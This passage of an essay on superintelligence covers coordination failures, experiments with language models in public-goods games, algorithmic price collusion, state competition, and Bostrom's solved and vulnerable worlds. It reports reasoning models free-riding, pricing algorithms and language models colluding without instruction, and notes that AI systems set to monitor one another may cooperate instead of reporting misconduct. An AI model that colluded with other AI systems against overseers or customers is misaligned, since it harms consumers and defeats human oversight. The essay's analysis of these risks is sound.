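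They argue that a superintelligence couldn't reliably foresee these reactions, because its own arrival would create situations with no precedent in its data, people would react to its predictions as well as its actions, and there are too many parties to model. They point to financial markets, where decades of better modelling haven't produced reliable long-range forecasts, because traders act on any pattern they can see until it disappears. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't give a superintelligence the right to impose its solution on people who disagree about what they want.

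These are good reasons to doubt that any machine could predict everything, but the umbrella program needs only to detect that its customers are annoyed. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes social skill, and a system that repeatedly failed to account for other people's reactions would hardly qualify. So this part of the argument applies best to systems that excel at fixed tests and do poorly at everything else, which is a real danger given how companies train them. The part about bad equilibria is harder to answer, because Braess's drivers still face an 80-minute journey even when they all predict it perfectly.

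Trivedi and colleagues also doubt that competition will select for cooperative AI. They say it does so only when parties meet repeatedly, can recognise each other and can punish cheats before they do too much damage. An AI agent may be anonymous, and its owner can retrain it or run it through a shell company. This fits the traders' example, in which the threat of losing future deals does not deter someone who can come back under another name.

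### Clever people in the laboratory

People who do well on reasoning tests cooperate more, at least under some conditions. In an experiment published in 2019, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos gave volunteers a test of completing abstract patterns, then split them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups. Pairs within each group played a game like the traders' for real money, with a 75 per cent chance after each round that they would play another.

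The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. With practice, the higher-scoring groups came to cooperate almost all the time, but the lower-scoring groups did not. The researchers also sorted people by personality. Agreeable and conscientious groups cooperated more at first, but this advantage faded.

When the researchers made another round less likely, the difference between the groups disappeared. Intelligence mattered most in games where a quick gain led to a larger loss later, so the high scorers were probably better at seeing that cheating would leave them worse off, rather than nicer.

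Garett Jones had found a similar pattern in 2008 by comparing older experiments at American universities. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points on their university's average SAT score. Universities differ in many other ways, though, so the 2019 experiment is better evidence.

### Language models play the same games

The results for AI look like the opposite. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a game in which four players start with 100 points each. Each player either keeps the points or puts them into a pot, which is doubled and divided equally. A contributor gets back only 50 of their own 100, so a player always ends up with more by keeping the points, whatever the others do. But if all four contribute, each ends up with 200 instead of 100.

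OpenAI's GPT-4o, which normally answers without a separate reasoning stage, contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When the researchers made it write out five or six steps of reasoning first, it contributed about 60 per cent less often. With 15 steps, it contributed a third of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer had a similar effect.

They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.

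| Company | Contributions in 100 trials, ordinary model | Contributions in 100 trials, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96 | 20 |
| Google | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 99 | 93 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a partial exception, because its small drop in this game could be due to chance. DeepSeek's ordinary model was already fairly ungenerous. OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, was also less likely to give up points to punish a player who had taken points from somebody else. It did so in 59 trials out of 100, compared with 98 for GPT-4o.

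Li and Shirado also ran ten rounds of the pot game with every mixture of GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, but GPT-4o gradually contributed less. With two of each, cooperation began at about 58 per cent and ended below 50. The reasoning model therefore earned more than the other members of its group but lowered the group's total earnings.

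*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer game that allows punishment. Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a pot, which grows by 60 per cent before the agents share it. Agents can also choose each round to join a group whose members may spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on punishment takes three from the agent being punished.

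Meta's Llama 3.3, which is not a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people in the 2006 experiment on which the researchers based their game. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed 5.4 on average, and its agents gave 5 or fewer in 69 per cent of cases. Another reasoning model, o3-mini at its medium setting, always joined the group with punishments but kept contributing about 11 tokens whatever happened. Two of the reasoning models played only one full game each because of the expense, so their results are weak evidence.

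The cooperative models also enforced cooperation differently from people. The human players punished more often than they rewarded, whereas all the models did the opposite, and GPT-4o hardly ever punished anyone. A group that rarely punishes might do well until someone cheats persistently.

More capable models did better in a fishing game that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. Five AI agents share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, the most it can hold. Whatever they leave each month doubles, up to that limit, so together they can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. Most models emptied the lake. Only the most capable sometimes kept the fish from running out, and the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did made the fish last longer.

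Elif Akata and colleagues found a similar benefit in repeated games between pairs. GPT-4 tended to stop cooperating for good after its partner cheated once, and it was bad at taking turns when the two players had different preferred outcomes. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. So more reasoning can help a model cooperate if it covers the right things, such as what the other player is likely to do.

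AI companies have since replaced all these models with much more capable ones, so the experiments are better evidence of what one style of training does than of how the systems of late 2026 would behave, let alone a superintelligence.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from the rules. The students knew they would probably meet the same partner again, so cheating could hurt them later. Li and Shirado's models mostly played once, and even in the ten-round game the researchers said only that future interactions were uncertain. A player who may never meet the others again loses 50 points by contributing. The students' honesty and o1's selfish choices could both come from skill at working out which choice brings the most benefit.

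That can't be the whole explanation, because o1 saw the results of every round in the longer game, and groups of four o1s still contributed only about a fifth of the time. In the game with punishments, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the agents new labels each round, so no agent could single out another for cheating in an earlier round. But people cooperated in the similar game from 2006, largely by punishing free-riders.

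Another difference is that the students were playing for money. Tokens are worth nothing to a language model, so its choice depends on how it interprets the experimenter's request. Reasoning models get much of their training on puzzles with a correct answer, and the textbook answer to a one-off game of this kind is to contribute nothing. The written reasoning of the models that stopped cooperating fits this explanation, as it was 32 percentage points more likely than that of the cooperative models to cite the standard game-theoretic solution. Li and Shirado also suggest that reasoning methods may have inherited a winner-takes-all approach from early work on poker programs, but this is only a guess.

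GPT-4o's generosity is also not a strong reason to prefer less intelligent models. It probably comes from training on human feedback, which rewards polite and helpful answers, and GPT-4o gave just as readily in a game where others could exploit it. Neither kind of model behaved like the students, who learned to be honest with partners who were honest in return.

These experiments give little reason to think that intelligence makes an agent kind or selfish. It makes an agent better at pursuing its aim under the rules it faces. In a badly designed game, a superintelligence would probably reach the bad equilibrium sooner than a less intelligent agent would. Companies can influence the aim, as Claude's results may suggest, and governments can influence some of the rules.

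### When cooperation is the problem

So far cooperation has been the good outcome, but whether it is good depends on who is cooperating. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported an experiment with two simple pricing algorithms in a simulated market. Each learned by trial and error which price earned the most, and they could not communicate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they had settled on prices well above the competitive level.

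The algorithms had found the traders' solution on their own. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, which made the first cut unprofitable. Both then gradually raised their prices again. The two sellers cooperated successfully, and their customers paid higher prices as a result.

Something similar may have happened at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose if both seemed to have adopted the software but not if only one had. They had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, so the evidence is indirect.

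Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which language models that set prices charged more than the competitive price, though nobody had told them to collude. In other experiments, models divided a market among themselves. Competition law mostly applies to agreements between sellers, and there may be no agreement in these cases.

The same problem could affect AI safety. Some researchers hope to have AI systems check one another's work and report misconduct. That plan relies on the systems not cooperating with each other, so it becomes less reliable as they get better at finding arrangements that suit them both.

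In other markets, clever competitors have the opposite problem, because any who stop competing lose out to the rest. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a cable between Chicago and New York that reportedly cost $300 million and cut the round trip for a message from about 16 milliseconds to 13. Traders wanted it because prices in the two cities move together, so whoever hears first about a change in one can profit in the other. Within a few years they had moved on to microwave links, which are even faster.

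Eric Budish and colleagues found that a typical opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but was worth about the same. Investment in speed had changed who made the profit without increasing it. In a later study of the London Stock Exchange, Budish and two co-authors counted more than 500 races a day to take such opportunities in the average large company's shares. Most often, a race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They estimated that these races cost other investors about $5 billion a year worldwide.

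That is a small share of what people trade, and computers have also made trading cheaper for ordinary investors. Budish and his colleagues have proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, perhaps ten a second, so that a tiny advantage in speed would rarely matter. But the exchanges that could introduce these auctions earn money by selling fast connections, so they have little reason to do it.

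### Competition between states

A country that falls behind its rivals risks more than a trading firm that leaves the race, because it may lose a war rather than some business. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) attributes military competition mainly to insecurity. No world government protects states, so each maintains its own strength, and one state's attempt to make itself safe alarms the others. AI could make this competition worse if it became the basis of both economic and military power.

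In 2024, Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe published a model of how such competition affects life inside a country. A government can choose only among forms of society that are strong enough to survive. Suppose a free society gives its people a welfare of 10 and has a military strength of 6, while a harsh one has a welfare of 4 and a strength of 5. The free society is then better on both measures. If a new technology raises the harsh society's strength to 8, a free country has to become harsh too or risk conquest, even though people in both countries would prefer every country to be free.

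New technology can also spread power more widely. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons favoured a small warrior elite, but iron was common enough to equip large armies. In modern times, countries with educated and fairly free citizens have usually been richer and stronger. The worry about superintelligence is that machines could do both the work and the fighting, so treating citizens well would no longer help a country compete.

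Historical evidence for this kind of selection is mixed. According to *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems*, competition speeds up centralisation only where states already have reasons to prefer direct rule. In low-density systems of states, it has produced larger but looser empires. The paper also questions the idea that war makes rulers take more from their subjects, arguing that rulers take as much as they can whether or not they have foreign enemies. If so, peace between superintelligent states would not by itself lead them to take less from their subjects.

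Competition between states has also pushed governments to adopt useful technology that they might otherwise have ignored. In the model, competition can reduce welfare, depending on which societies the technology makes strongest. Nobody yet knows which societies superintelligence would make strongest.

### Ways out

A toll could help Braess's drivers without a superintelligence. If the council charged a toll on the shortcut worth 22.5 minutes of a driver's time, 500 drivers would use it and the rest would keep to the old routes. If the council then split the money equally among all 4,000, everyone would be as well off as if the journey were free and took 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the shortcut opened. Trivedi and colleagues want researchers to design this sort of institution for AI. But the toll requires a council that can enforce it, and rival governments have no such authority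 above them.

Some optimists hope that AI agents could reach good outcomes by bargaining instead. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people could settle any conflict over a harm to everyone's advantage. If 300 neighbours together valued quiet more than it would cost a factory owner to provide it, they could pay him to stop the noise. In practice, it is very hard to get 300 people to agree on who pays what. AI agents might do it in a second, a possibility that Peyman Shahidi and colleagues discussed in 2025 as a "Coasean singularity".

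Easier bargaining would help with many everyday disputes, but the parties need clear rights to bargain over, agents that are loyal to them, and a way to enforce the result. The drivers could easily agree to avoid the shortcut, for example, but each would still save 25 minutes by breaking the agreement. Everyone affected also has to take part, or the bargain may be a cartel. Someone who has nothing the others want will get little from even the most efficient negotiation.

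Intelligence doesn't remove the incentive to bluff, either. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation secret, and a sale might not be worthwhile, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile sale happens unless an outsider subsidises it or somebody has to take part at a loss. A seller who would accept £50 has a reason to claim he needs £70, so some good deals fail. Two superintelligent agents would face the same difficulty unless they could prove what their clients really wanted.

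Machines might be able to offer that sort of proof about themselves. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before acting. Suppose a trader's program sends the goods if the other program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise sends an empty box. If both traders submit this program, both send the goods, even if they trade only once. Neither gains by submitting something else, because the other trader's program would then send an empty box. Researchers later found ways for programs that aren't identical to cooperate too.

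Reading each other's code would give AI systems an advantage over human diplomats, who can't inspect each other's intentions directly. It works only if the code shown is the code that will run and its owner can't replace it afterwards. Current AI systems are also much harder to read than Tennenholtz's program. They consist of billions of numbers, and experts who have all of them still can't reliably predict what a system will do. Superintelligent systems might learn to verify one another while humans still can't understand them, and they could use binding commitments for threats and price-fixing as easily as for peace treaties.

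The most drastic solution is a single superintelligence with no rivals, which could direct the traffic itself. The best average it could achieve for Braess's drivers is the same 64.7 minutes. Without tolls or payments, 500 of them would get to work in 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would take 67.5. Someone would have to decide who got the quick route, and the drivers would have no way to appeal.

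Trivedi and colleagues call it unfair to compare a well-aligned single system with a poorly understood group of competing ones. A single system would still act among people and institutions that adapt to it, and if its aims were slightly wrong, no other system could correct it. That seems right, though people's reactions would be less of a problem for a system powerful enough to make all the rules than they are for the umbrella program. But if that system were one of the large collectives that Genewein and colleagues describe, the dilemmas might reappear inside it.

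This solution therefore assumes that the system's aims are right from the start, that it stays unified, and that nobody abuses its concentrated power. It also assumes that the world can reach that point safely. If several companies or governments expect the winner to have no rivals, each has a very strong reason to hurry and cut corners on safety, which would make the race to build the system more dangerous.

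## Which problems would remain if every technical one were solved?

Suppose a superintelligence is built and aligned, nobody has seized it, and everyone on Earth has good food, good health and a comfortable home. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) calls this a "solved world", where human effort no longer serves any practical purpose. People there would still compare themselves with their neighbours, disagree about how to live, and want something to do all day.

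### Status

No amount of production can change people's average rank. If five neighbours own boats that are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 metres long, and a superintelligence makes every boat ten times as long, the neighbour who came last has a 50-metre yacht but still comes last. He can move up a place only if someone else moves down one. The places from 1 to 5 add up to 15 however long the boats are, so the average place is always 3. Among n people, it is always (n + 1)/2.

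In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, the economist Fred Hirsch argued that growth can never satisfy everyone's desire for distinction, exclusive access or leadership. He coined the term "positional goods" for such things and expected people to want them more as they became richer, so extra output would do less and less to give people what they want. He also included things that crowding spoils, such as a quiet beach. A superintelligence could probably provide more quiet beaches, by building them or by making very good virtual ones, but a copy of a lake house won't satisfy a woman who wants the original because her mother lived there.

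John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that within a century people would need to work only about 15 hours a week. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom guesses that people work about 25 per cent less than they did then. They have spent most of their extra wealth instead, and he thinks much of it has gone on trying to outdo one another. He imagines two billionaires who both want the world's biggest yacht. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first has to add 20 metres, and this can go on for ever.

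In a solved world, nobody could win such a contest by working longer hours, because machines would do nearly every job better. That might be a relief, but people could compete in other ways. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) expects that charisma, memorable looks and meeting people face to face will matter more. He says he has made about two and a half times as many in-person appearances since GPT-4 came out, and is writing fewer books.

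Hirsch's critics agree with him that the supply of some goods is inherently limited. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*, thinks he drew needlessly bleak conclusions from this. Nye, in *Economic Growth. Part II. Irreducible Inequality*, even regards competition for positional goods as a force that spreads the benefits of growth. For example, a banker might pay a retired fisherman a fortune for his cottage by the sea.

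People can also compete in many separate rankings. If 100 people hold 100 contests, and each person has an equal chance in every one, each has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of winning nothing. On average, about 63 of them would win at least one contest. Talent is less evenly spread than that, and winning is little comfort to someone who doesn't care about the contest. Some positions, such as head of government, can also be held by only one person at a time. But more rankings would give many more people something to be proud of.

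Low status may harm people even when they aren't poor. Michael Marmot and colleagues followed male civil servants in London for ten years and found that those in the lowest grade died at about three times the rate of those in the highest. Rank may not have caused all of the difference, since the lowest grade also earned less, smoked more and had less control over their work. A superintelligence could presumably treat their heart disease, but some might still mind having the lowest rank.

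### Disagreement

An aligned machine does what people intend, but people often intend different things. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara own a valley together. A superintelligence offers them a forest, a lake or a village there, but there is room for only one.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Forest | Lake | Village |
| Ben | Lake | Village | Forest |
| Cara | Village | Forest | Lake |

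Ann and Cara prefer the forest to the lake. Ann and Ben prefer the lake to the village. But Ben and Cara prefer the village to the forest, so whatever the three choose, a majority would rather have something else. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, whoever sets the order determines the result. The village wins if they start with forest against lake, and the forest wins if they start with lake against village. Explaining the options better wouldn't help, because all three already understand them.

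The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer voting rule can entirely avoid this sort of trouble. He considered rules that turn each person's ranking of the options into a ranking for the group. With at least two voters and at least three options, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings the voters have.
- The group's ranking is consistent, so if it puts forest above lake and lake above village, it also puts forest above village.
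- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

Majority voting breaks the consistency condition, as the valley shows. Awarding points avoids cycles but breaks the condition about pairs. Suppose five voters each give 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second. Three of them rank forest, lake, village, and the other two rank lake, village, forest. The lake wins with 7 points to the forest's 6. If those two voters then move the village to last place, the forest wins by 8 to 7, though nobody has changed their mind about whether the forest is better than the lake.

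A superintelligence can't find a voting rule that Arrow proved doesn't exist. But majority voting doesn't always produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If every ranking is equally likely, three voters choosing among three options will produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6 per cent. With a very large number of voters, the figure is about 9 per cent. More options make cycles more likely, but real opinions aren't random and often fall along a single scale. If people are choosing the temperature of a swimming pool, and each prefers temperatures closer to their own favourite, the middle voter's favourite beats any other in a majority vote.

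Arrow's rules also don't account for how strongly people feel. If Ann would be heartbroken without her forest and the others hardly care, giving her the forest seems sensible. A superintelligence might measure such feelings much better than an election does, but people would still have to agree on how to compare Ann's disappointment with Ben's. If resources were plentiful, it would be easier to build three valleys. That would end many quarrels, but not those over decisions that affect everyone, such as whether to let parents redesign their children or whether some digital minds deserve rights. Voting on rights for digital minds would be hard because people would first have to decide whether those minds get a vote.

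In some disputes, people don't agree on what the problem is. In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, called such problems "wicked". They contrasted them with "tame" problems, such as an equation or a chess puzzle, where everyone can tell when it has been solved. In one of their examples, street crime, someone who blames a shortage of police wants to hire more, while someone who blames guns wants to remove them. Wicked problems have no definite end, and planners can't experiment freely because each attempt changes people's lives.

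AI companions could become a wicked problem in a solved world. Bostrom expects that some people may find them more compelling than human friends. A father might see his daughter talking to a machine all day and think she is lonely, while she thinks it is the best friend she has ever had. Bostrom wonders whether older people's dislike of the idea comes partly from their upbringing. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed him, said he would care a lot about whether the companion was conscious. A superintelligence could find out how the daughter is likely to feel at forty, and perhaps whether her friend is conscious. That would settle part of the argument, but she and her father might still disagree about whether a happy life without human friends is a good one.

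Still, better information and compromise do shrink many disputes. Amodei thinks that basic intuitions about fairness and autonomy tend to bring people together. He says it is easy to argue that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases, and from there that everyone's children deserve the same protection. He also hopes that AI will help citizens find common ground, and there is some evidence that it can. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported that an AI system wrote statements for groups of British people who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. But agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on a policy that costs some members money.

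Bostrom's idea of asking a superintelligence what people would want after very long reflection could settle much more. But in his 2003 paper, he said that a machine could outdo people at ethics only to the extent that ethical questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach. If they do, people who reflected for long enough might all reach the same answers, and the machine could provide those answers sooner.

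Professional philosophers still disagree about ethics. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, about 37 per cent favoured theories based on virtue, 32 per cent theories based on duties, and 31 per cent theories that judge acts by their consequences. This is only weak evidence about what people would conclude after a thousand years of thought with better brains, and philosophers with different theories often agree on practical matters. But reflection might not lead even one person to a single answer. Bostrom told Greenberg that people's conclusions about the future may depend quite a lot on the attitude they start with. If so, the machine would have to choose a starting point, and that choice could determine the answer.

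Even if each person did reach a settled view after reflection, Ann might still want a forest, Ben a lake and Cara a village. Their carefully considered rankings would then cycle just as the hasty ones did. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on people's reflective wishes where they agree, and be much more cautious where they don't. Under that rule it could probably end malaria, but the rule wouldn't settle what to do with the valley. Doing nothing isn't neutral either, because delay helps Ann if the valley is already turning into a forest.

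### Purpose

The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also called *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom worries less about the end of jobs than about what he calls "deep redundancy". Bostrom thinks people could cope with losing paid work, the shallow kind of redundancy, by learning to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. In a deeply redundant world, even the things people do for their own benefit would lose their point. Nobody would need to go running, because tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept, and nobody would need to study Italian, because a machine could edit the language into their brains. Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together, and wonders what would give people's lives shape without those needs.

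According to The Independent, he offers "five rings of defence" against futility. The simplest is pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly because they associate it with drug addicts on dirty mattresses. People could also have richer experiences, such as understanding a deep truth or admiring something beautiful. They could do things for their own sake, and give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. Finally, they would still have ties to other people and to traditions. For example, a machine could write a better wedding speech than the bride's brother, but if she wants him to write it and he cares about what she wants, he has a real reason to do it himself.

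Bostrom suspects that people now hardly notice some other values, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which can't be seen in daylight. If people no longer had to worry about wars and rent, these values might begin to matter more.

Hammerton points out that if machines made all human effort redundant, life might still lack meaning on some accounts. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which nobody could do in that situation. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but objects that Bostrom doesn't defend it against rival theories or explain how to weigh extra pleasure against lost meaning.

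The philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a similar world in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a utopia where people could have anything they wanted at once. He concluded that they would have nothing left to do but play games. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer, for example, wants the ball in the hole but accepts a rule against carrying it there, because without the rule there would be no golf. People in the utopia could turn their old jobs into games too. A scientist could refuse to look up the answer, as someone doing a crossword ignores the solution at the back. But Suits also imagined people deciding that a life of games wasn't worth living, and persuading themselves that the world really needed houses built by hand.

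Cowen wouldn't necessarily call that self-deception. He thinks people will still care that a human wrote a song or a work of philosophy, even if a machine could write a better one. He also expects people to have too much meaning for a long time, because they will have to rebuild nearly every institution. That may be true of the next few decades, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's question about what happens once the rebuilding is finished, or once machines can do it without us.

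Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* questions whether even sport would survive. If scientists completely understood genes and training, a computer could tell a weightlifter exactly how much she would be able to lift in two years, and there would be little suspense. The review prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only briefly, which is to have zones where people could climb a mountain without any machine to rescue them. But people would still have to decide whether machines should save a climber who falls into a crevasse and begs for help, if she had agreed beforehand that they wouldn't. The review suggests that the politics of settling such questions might itself be a source of meaning.

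In his "Fun Theory" posts, listed in LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence*, Yudkowsky would leave people some real problems to solve. In *High Challenge*, he imagines technological progress ending with everyone staring at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". Nobody would buy a game that consisted only of that screen, because players want something difficult to do. He thinks a good future would replace tedious work with more interesting challenges rather than eliminate effort. In another post, "Free to Optimize", he suggests that a superintelligence might set fair background rules and then let people run their own lives, rather than constantly stepping in to improve them. People's effort would then stay useful only because the superintelligence withheld help it could give, which seems acceptable when someone is building a boat but not when someone has cancer.

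Amodei is less worried about purpose than about how people would earn a living. He notes that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind much. He enjoys swimming and video games even though others are far better at them. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. This is a good answer to people who fear being second best to a machine, but it is less reassuring if the machine also becomes a better friend, because people would then be second best in relationships too.

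### What happens to people who don't need to work

Lottery winners offer a rough test of how plenty affects people. In 1978 Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 22 winners of the Illinois lottery with 22 people from the same areas. The winners rated their happiness at 4.0 out of 5 and the others at 3.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday things, such as eating breakfast or talking to a friend. Twenty-two winners are far too few to prove that wealth doesn't make anyone happier, though people often cite the study as proof of that.

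Erik Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed a much larger sample, more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players, between 5 and 22 years after a draw. They reported in 2020 that people who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, with no sign that the effect faded. The effect was small, at about 0.04 of a standard deviation for every $100,000, and the effect on happiness was smaller still. Winners didn't generally give up work. David Cesarini and colleagues found that winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1 per cent of the prize, or roughly $1,100 a year for someone who won $100,000.

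People who lose their jobs have much worse mental health. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined hundreds of studies in 2009 and found that 34 per cent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 per cent of people in work. Some probably lost their jobs because they were already unwell, but studies that followed people over time found that mental health got worse after a job loss and recovered when people found work.

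Losing income explains only part of this. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, most of whom had very little to do. They gave one group paid work and another a similar amount of money without work, and compared both with a third group. Work improved wellbeing much more than money alone did. When the researchers offered workers the chance to continue for a while without pay, 66 per cent were willing.

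But some of the distress seems to come from not doing what other people expect. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, though they still had no job. As pensioners, they were no longer expected to work. If hardly anyone worked, not having a job would presumably carry no shame either.

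These studies offer some guidance about a world without jobs, but much less about Bostrom's solved world. The lottery winners still had children to bring up and friends who relied on them, and they could go back to work if they got bored. The refugees had lost their homes as well as their occupations, so work may have meant more to them than it would to people who had everything else they wanted. No participant in any of the studies lived with a machine that was better than they were at being a parent or a friend.

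### A good world and a perfect one

Competition for status is mostly an obstacle to a perfect world rather than a good one. Someone with good health, close friends and great wealth can have an excellent life without ranking first. The competition becomes more serious when high status brings power over other people, because those at the bottom can then lose much more than status.

People's need for purpose probably wouldn't prevent a good world either. Work that makes people feel needed clearly matters to many of them, and money alone may not replace it, so a government that gave everyone a generous income and then left them alone could make a lot of people miserable. But people already find purpose in games, families and religious traditions, and they would have far more time for them. If machines made even friends and parents redundant, it is much harder to say whether people would still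 find purpose, and Yudkowsky's suggestion that the machines should hold back looks more attractive.

Disagreement can be an obstacle to a good world, because some decisions bind everybody and may be permanent. A person could have every comfort and still believe that her neighbours were keeping conscious digital minds as slaves. If she was right, the world would not be good, however content everyone else was. In a democracy today, people who lose an argument can usually try again at the next election. A superintelligence that settled such questions permanently would take that chance away, even if it had asked everyone first.

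## Could the new problems be worse than the old ones?

Permanently losing an argument about digital minds would be bad enough, but a superintelligence might also make it possible to kill everyone or to put a few people in charge forever. One such disaster could outweigh a great many solved problems.

Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and stakes everything on each of twenty bets. Every bet has a 95 per cent chance of doubling the money and a 5 per cent chance of losing it all. On average the money grows by 90 per cent with each bet, so the average result after twenty is about £376,000. But the chance of winning all twenty is only 36 per cent. Otherwise, the gambler ends up with nothing and can't play again. New technology could affect the world in the same way if it usually made life much better but occasionally made a fatal mistake possible.

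### An urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck. If somebody does, people won't be able to un-invent it.

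Bostrom asks what would have happened if Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. (Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.) Szilard couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the physicists would have wondered what was so dangerous, and some would have worked it out. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to commit mass destruction and impossible to deter, which is more than 8,000 people in today's population.

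Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the present state of affairs, in which police can't reliably stop every small group that plans a crime, no authority can make countries cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have all sorts of motives. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's people, or more than halving the world's output for over a decade.

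Cheap weapons are only one way the new problems could be worse than the old ones. If a new technology let two nuclear powers find each other's submarines, the one that struck first might survive, so even sane governments could each attack for fear of being attacked first. Millions of people could also cause a disaster by each doing a little harm. If the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, their emissions might already have caused one.

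Or scientists might make a mistake. In 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to release as much energy as 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tonnes, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues correctly calculated that it wouldn't.

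Bostrom thinks the only general protection would be extremely effective policing and strong global government. Reducing the number of people who want to destroy things would help less than one might expect. Suppose it would take an unknown number of such people to cause a catastrophe, somewhere between one and a million, and the number is equally likely to fall within each of the six factors of ten in that range. Halving the number of willing people would then cut the chance of catastrophe by only about 5 percentage points, because log₁₀2 is about 0.3 and 0.3/6 is 0.05.

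The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the urn is a very crude model. Engineers develop technologies in steps that build on earlier ones, so he thinks researchers could map the possibilities and find the dangerous ones in advance, just as a good mechanic can find a fault without knowing every one of a car's thousands of parts. An encouraging example came in 2024, when a group of scientists warned against creating "mirror life", bacteria built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Amodei explains that existing organisms might be unable to digest them, so in the worst case they could crowd out all other life. The scientists thought such bacteria might be possible in one to a few decades, so they identified a potential black ball well ahead of time. But a map of dangerous inventions would also help anyone looking for one, which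 was Szilard's difficulty.

Ćirković also worries that surveillance would create more of the people it was meant to catch, because oppression makes some of its victims want to cause destruction. His main example comes from a novel, Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, whose heroine invites aliens to invade after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence, and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, formed in a democracy. Still, if everyone wore a camera and microphone round their neck, as in one of Bostrom's scenarios, a world government that turned bad would have so much information that it would be almost impossible to remove.

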